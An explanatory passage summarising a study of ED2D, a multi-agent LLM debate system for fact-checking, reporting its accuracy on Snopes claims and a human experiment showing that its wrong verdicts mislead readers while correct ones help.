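The most demanding test used 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes assessed in the first half of 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended.

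| Method | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Simple debate | 68.5% | 70.7% |
| Five-stage debate (ED2D with retrieval) | 74.1% | 77.9% |

Retrieval helped the five-stage debate by 3.8 points here and by 1.4 and 2.8 points on two older collections. It helped the direct question much more, which suggests that debate and retrieval partly correct the same mistakes. The label on a passage shows only which side it favours, not whether the passage is relevant enough to settle the claim or whether a rebuttal that cites it is sound.

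ED2D accepted 195 of the Snopes claims as true, and 146 of those were true. In total, 196 claims were true, so its precision and recall were both about 75%.

### When the wrong verdict persuades

Han and colleagues then tested how the debates affected 200 people. Half saw claims ED2D had judged correctly, and half saw claims it had misjudged. Within each half, groups of 25 read the claims with no explanation, with ED2D's verdict and full debate, with the Snopes article, or with both. Everyone knew that some explanations might be unreliable AI output, and correct answers earned a bonus. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly.

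| Claims | No explanation | ED2D | Snopes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, ED2D right | 63.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| True, ED2D right | 67.4% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| False, ED2D wrong | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |
| True, ED2D wrong | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |

A wrong verdict lowered accuracy by about 17 points, roughly as much as a right one raised it. People also became more willing to share false claims that ED2D had endorsed. The transcript included the losing team's arguments, so these readers could read rebuttals of the wrong verdict. Unlike the judges in the COVID-19 debates, they also saw which side the system had declared the winner, which may have discouraged them from weighing the arguments themselves.

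The Snopes article only partly protected readers from ED2D's mistakes. Adding a wrong ED2D verdict to the article reduced readers' accuracy by 13 points on false claims and 7 on true ones, though they still did better than people who saw no explanation.

These results can be combined with ED2D's error rates to estimate its overall effect. ED2D misjudged 19% of the false claims and 26% of the true ones. Across all the claims, its explanations would raise readers' accuracy from about 63% to 73% on false claims and from 68% to 74% on true ones. For readers who already had the Snopes article, the benefit almost disappears: accuracy would go from about 85% to 84% on false claims and from 87% to 88% on true ones. (These estimates are rough because different people saw the claims that ED2D got right and wrong.)

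Reading good debates may have a more lasting benefit. People who had seen ED2D's correct explanations later judged ten new claims without help and got 75.9% right, compared with 66.9% for people who had seen no explanations. Han and colleagues did not test the people who had read the mistaken debates in this way, so it is unknown whether those readers became worse at judging new claims.

One possible safeguard is to withhold the verdict when the panel's scores are close. ED2D already produces the scores but reduces them to "real" or "fake", so a narrow win looks as certain as a decisive one. This safeguard would help only if close scores were more often wrong, which Han and colleagues don't report.
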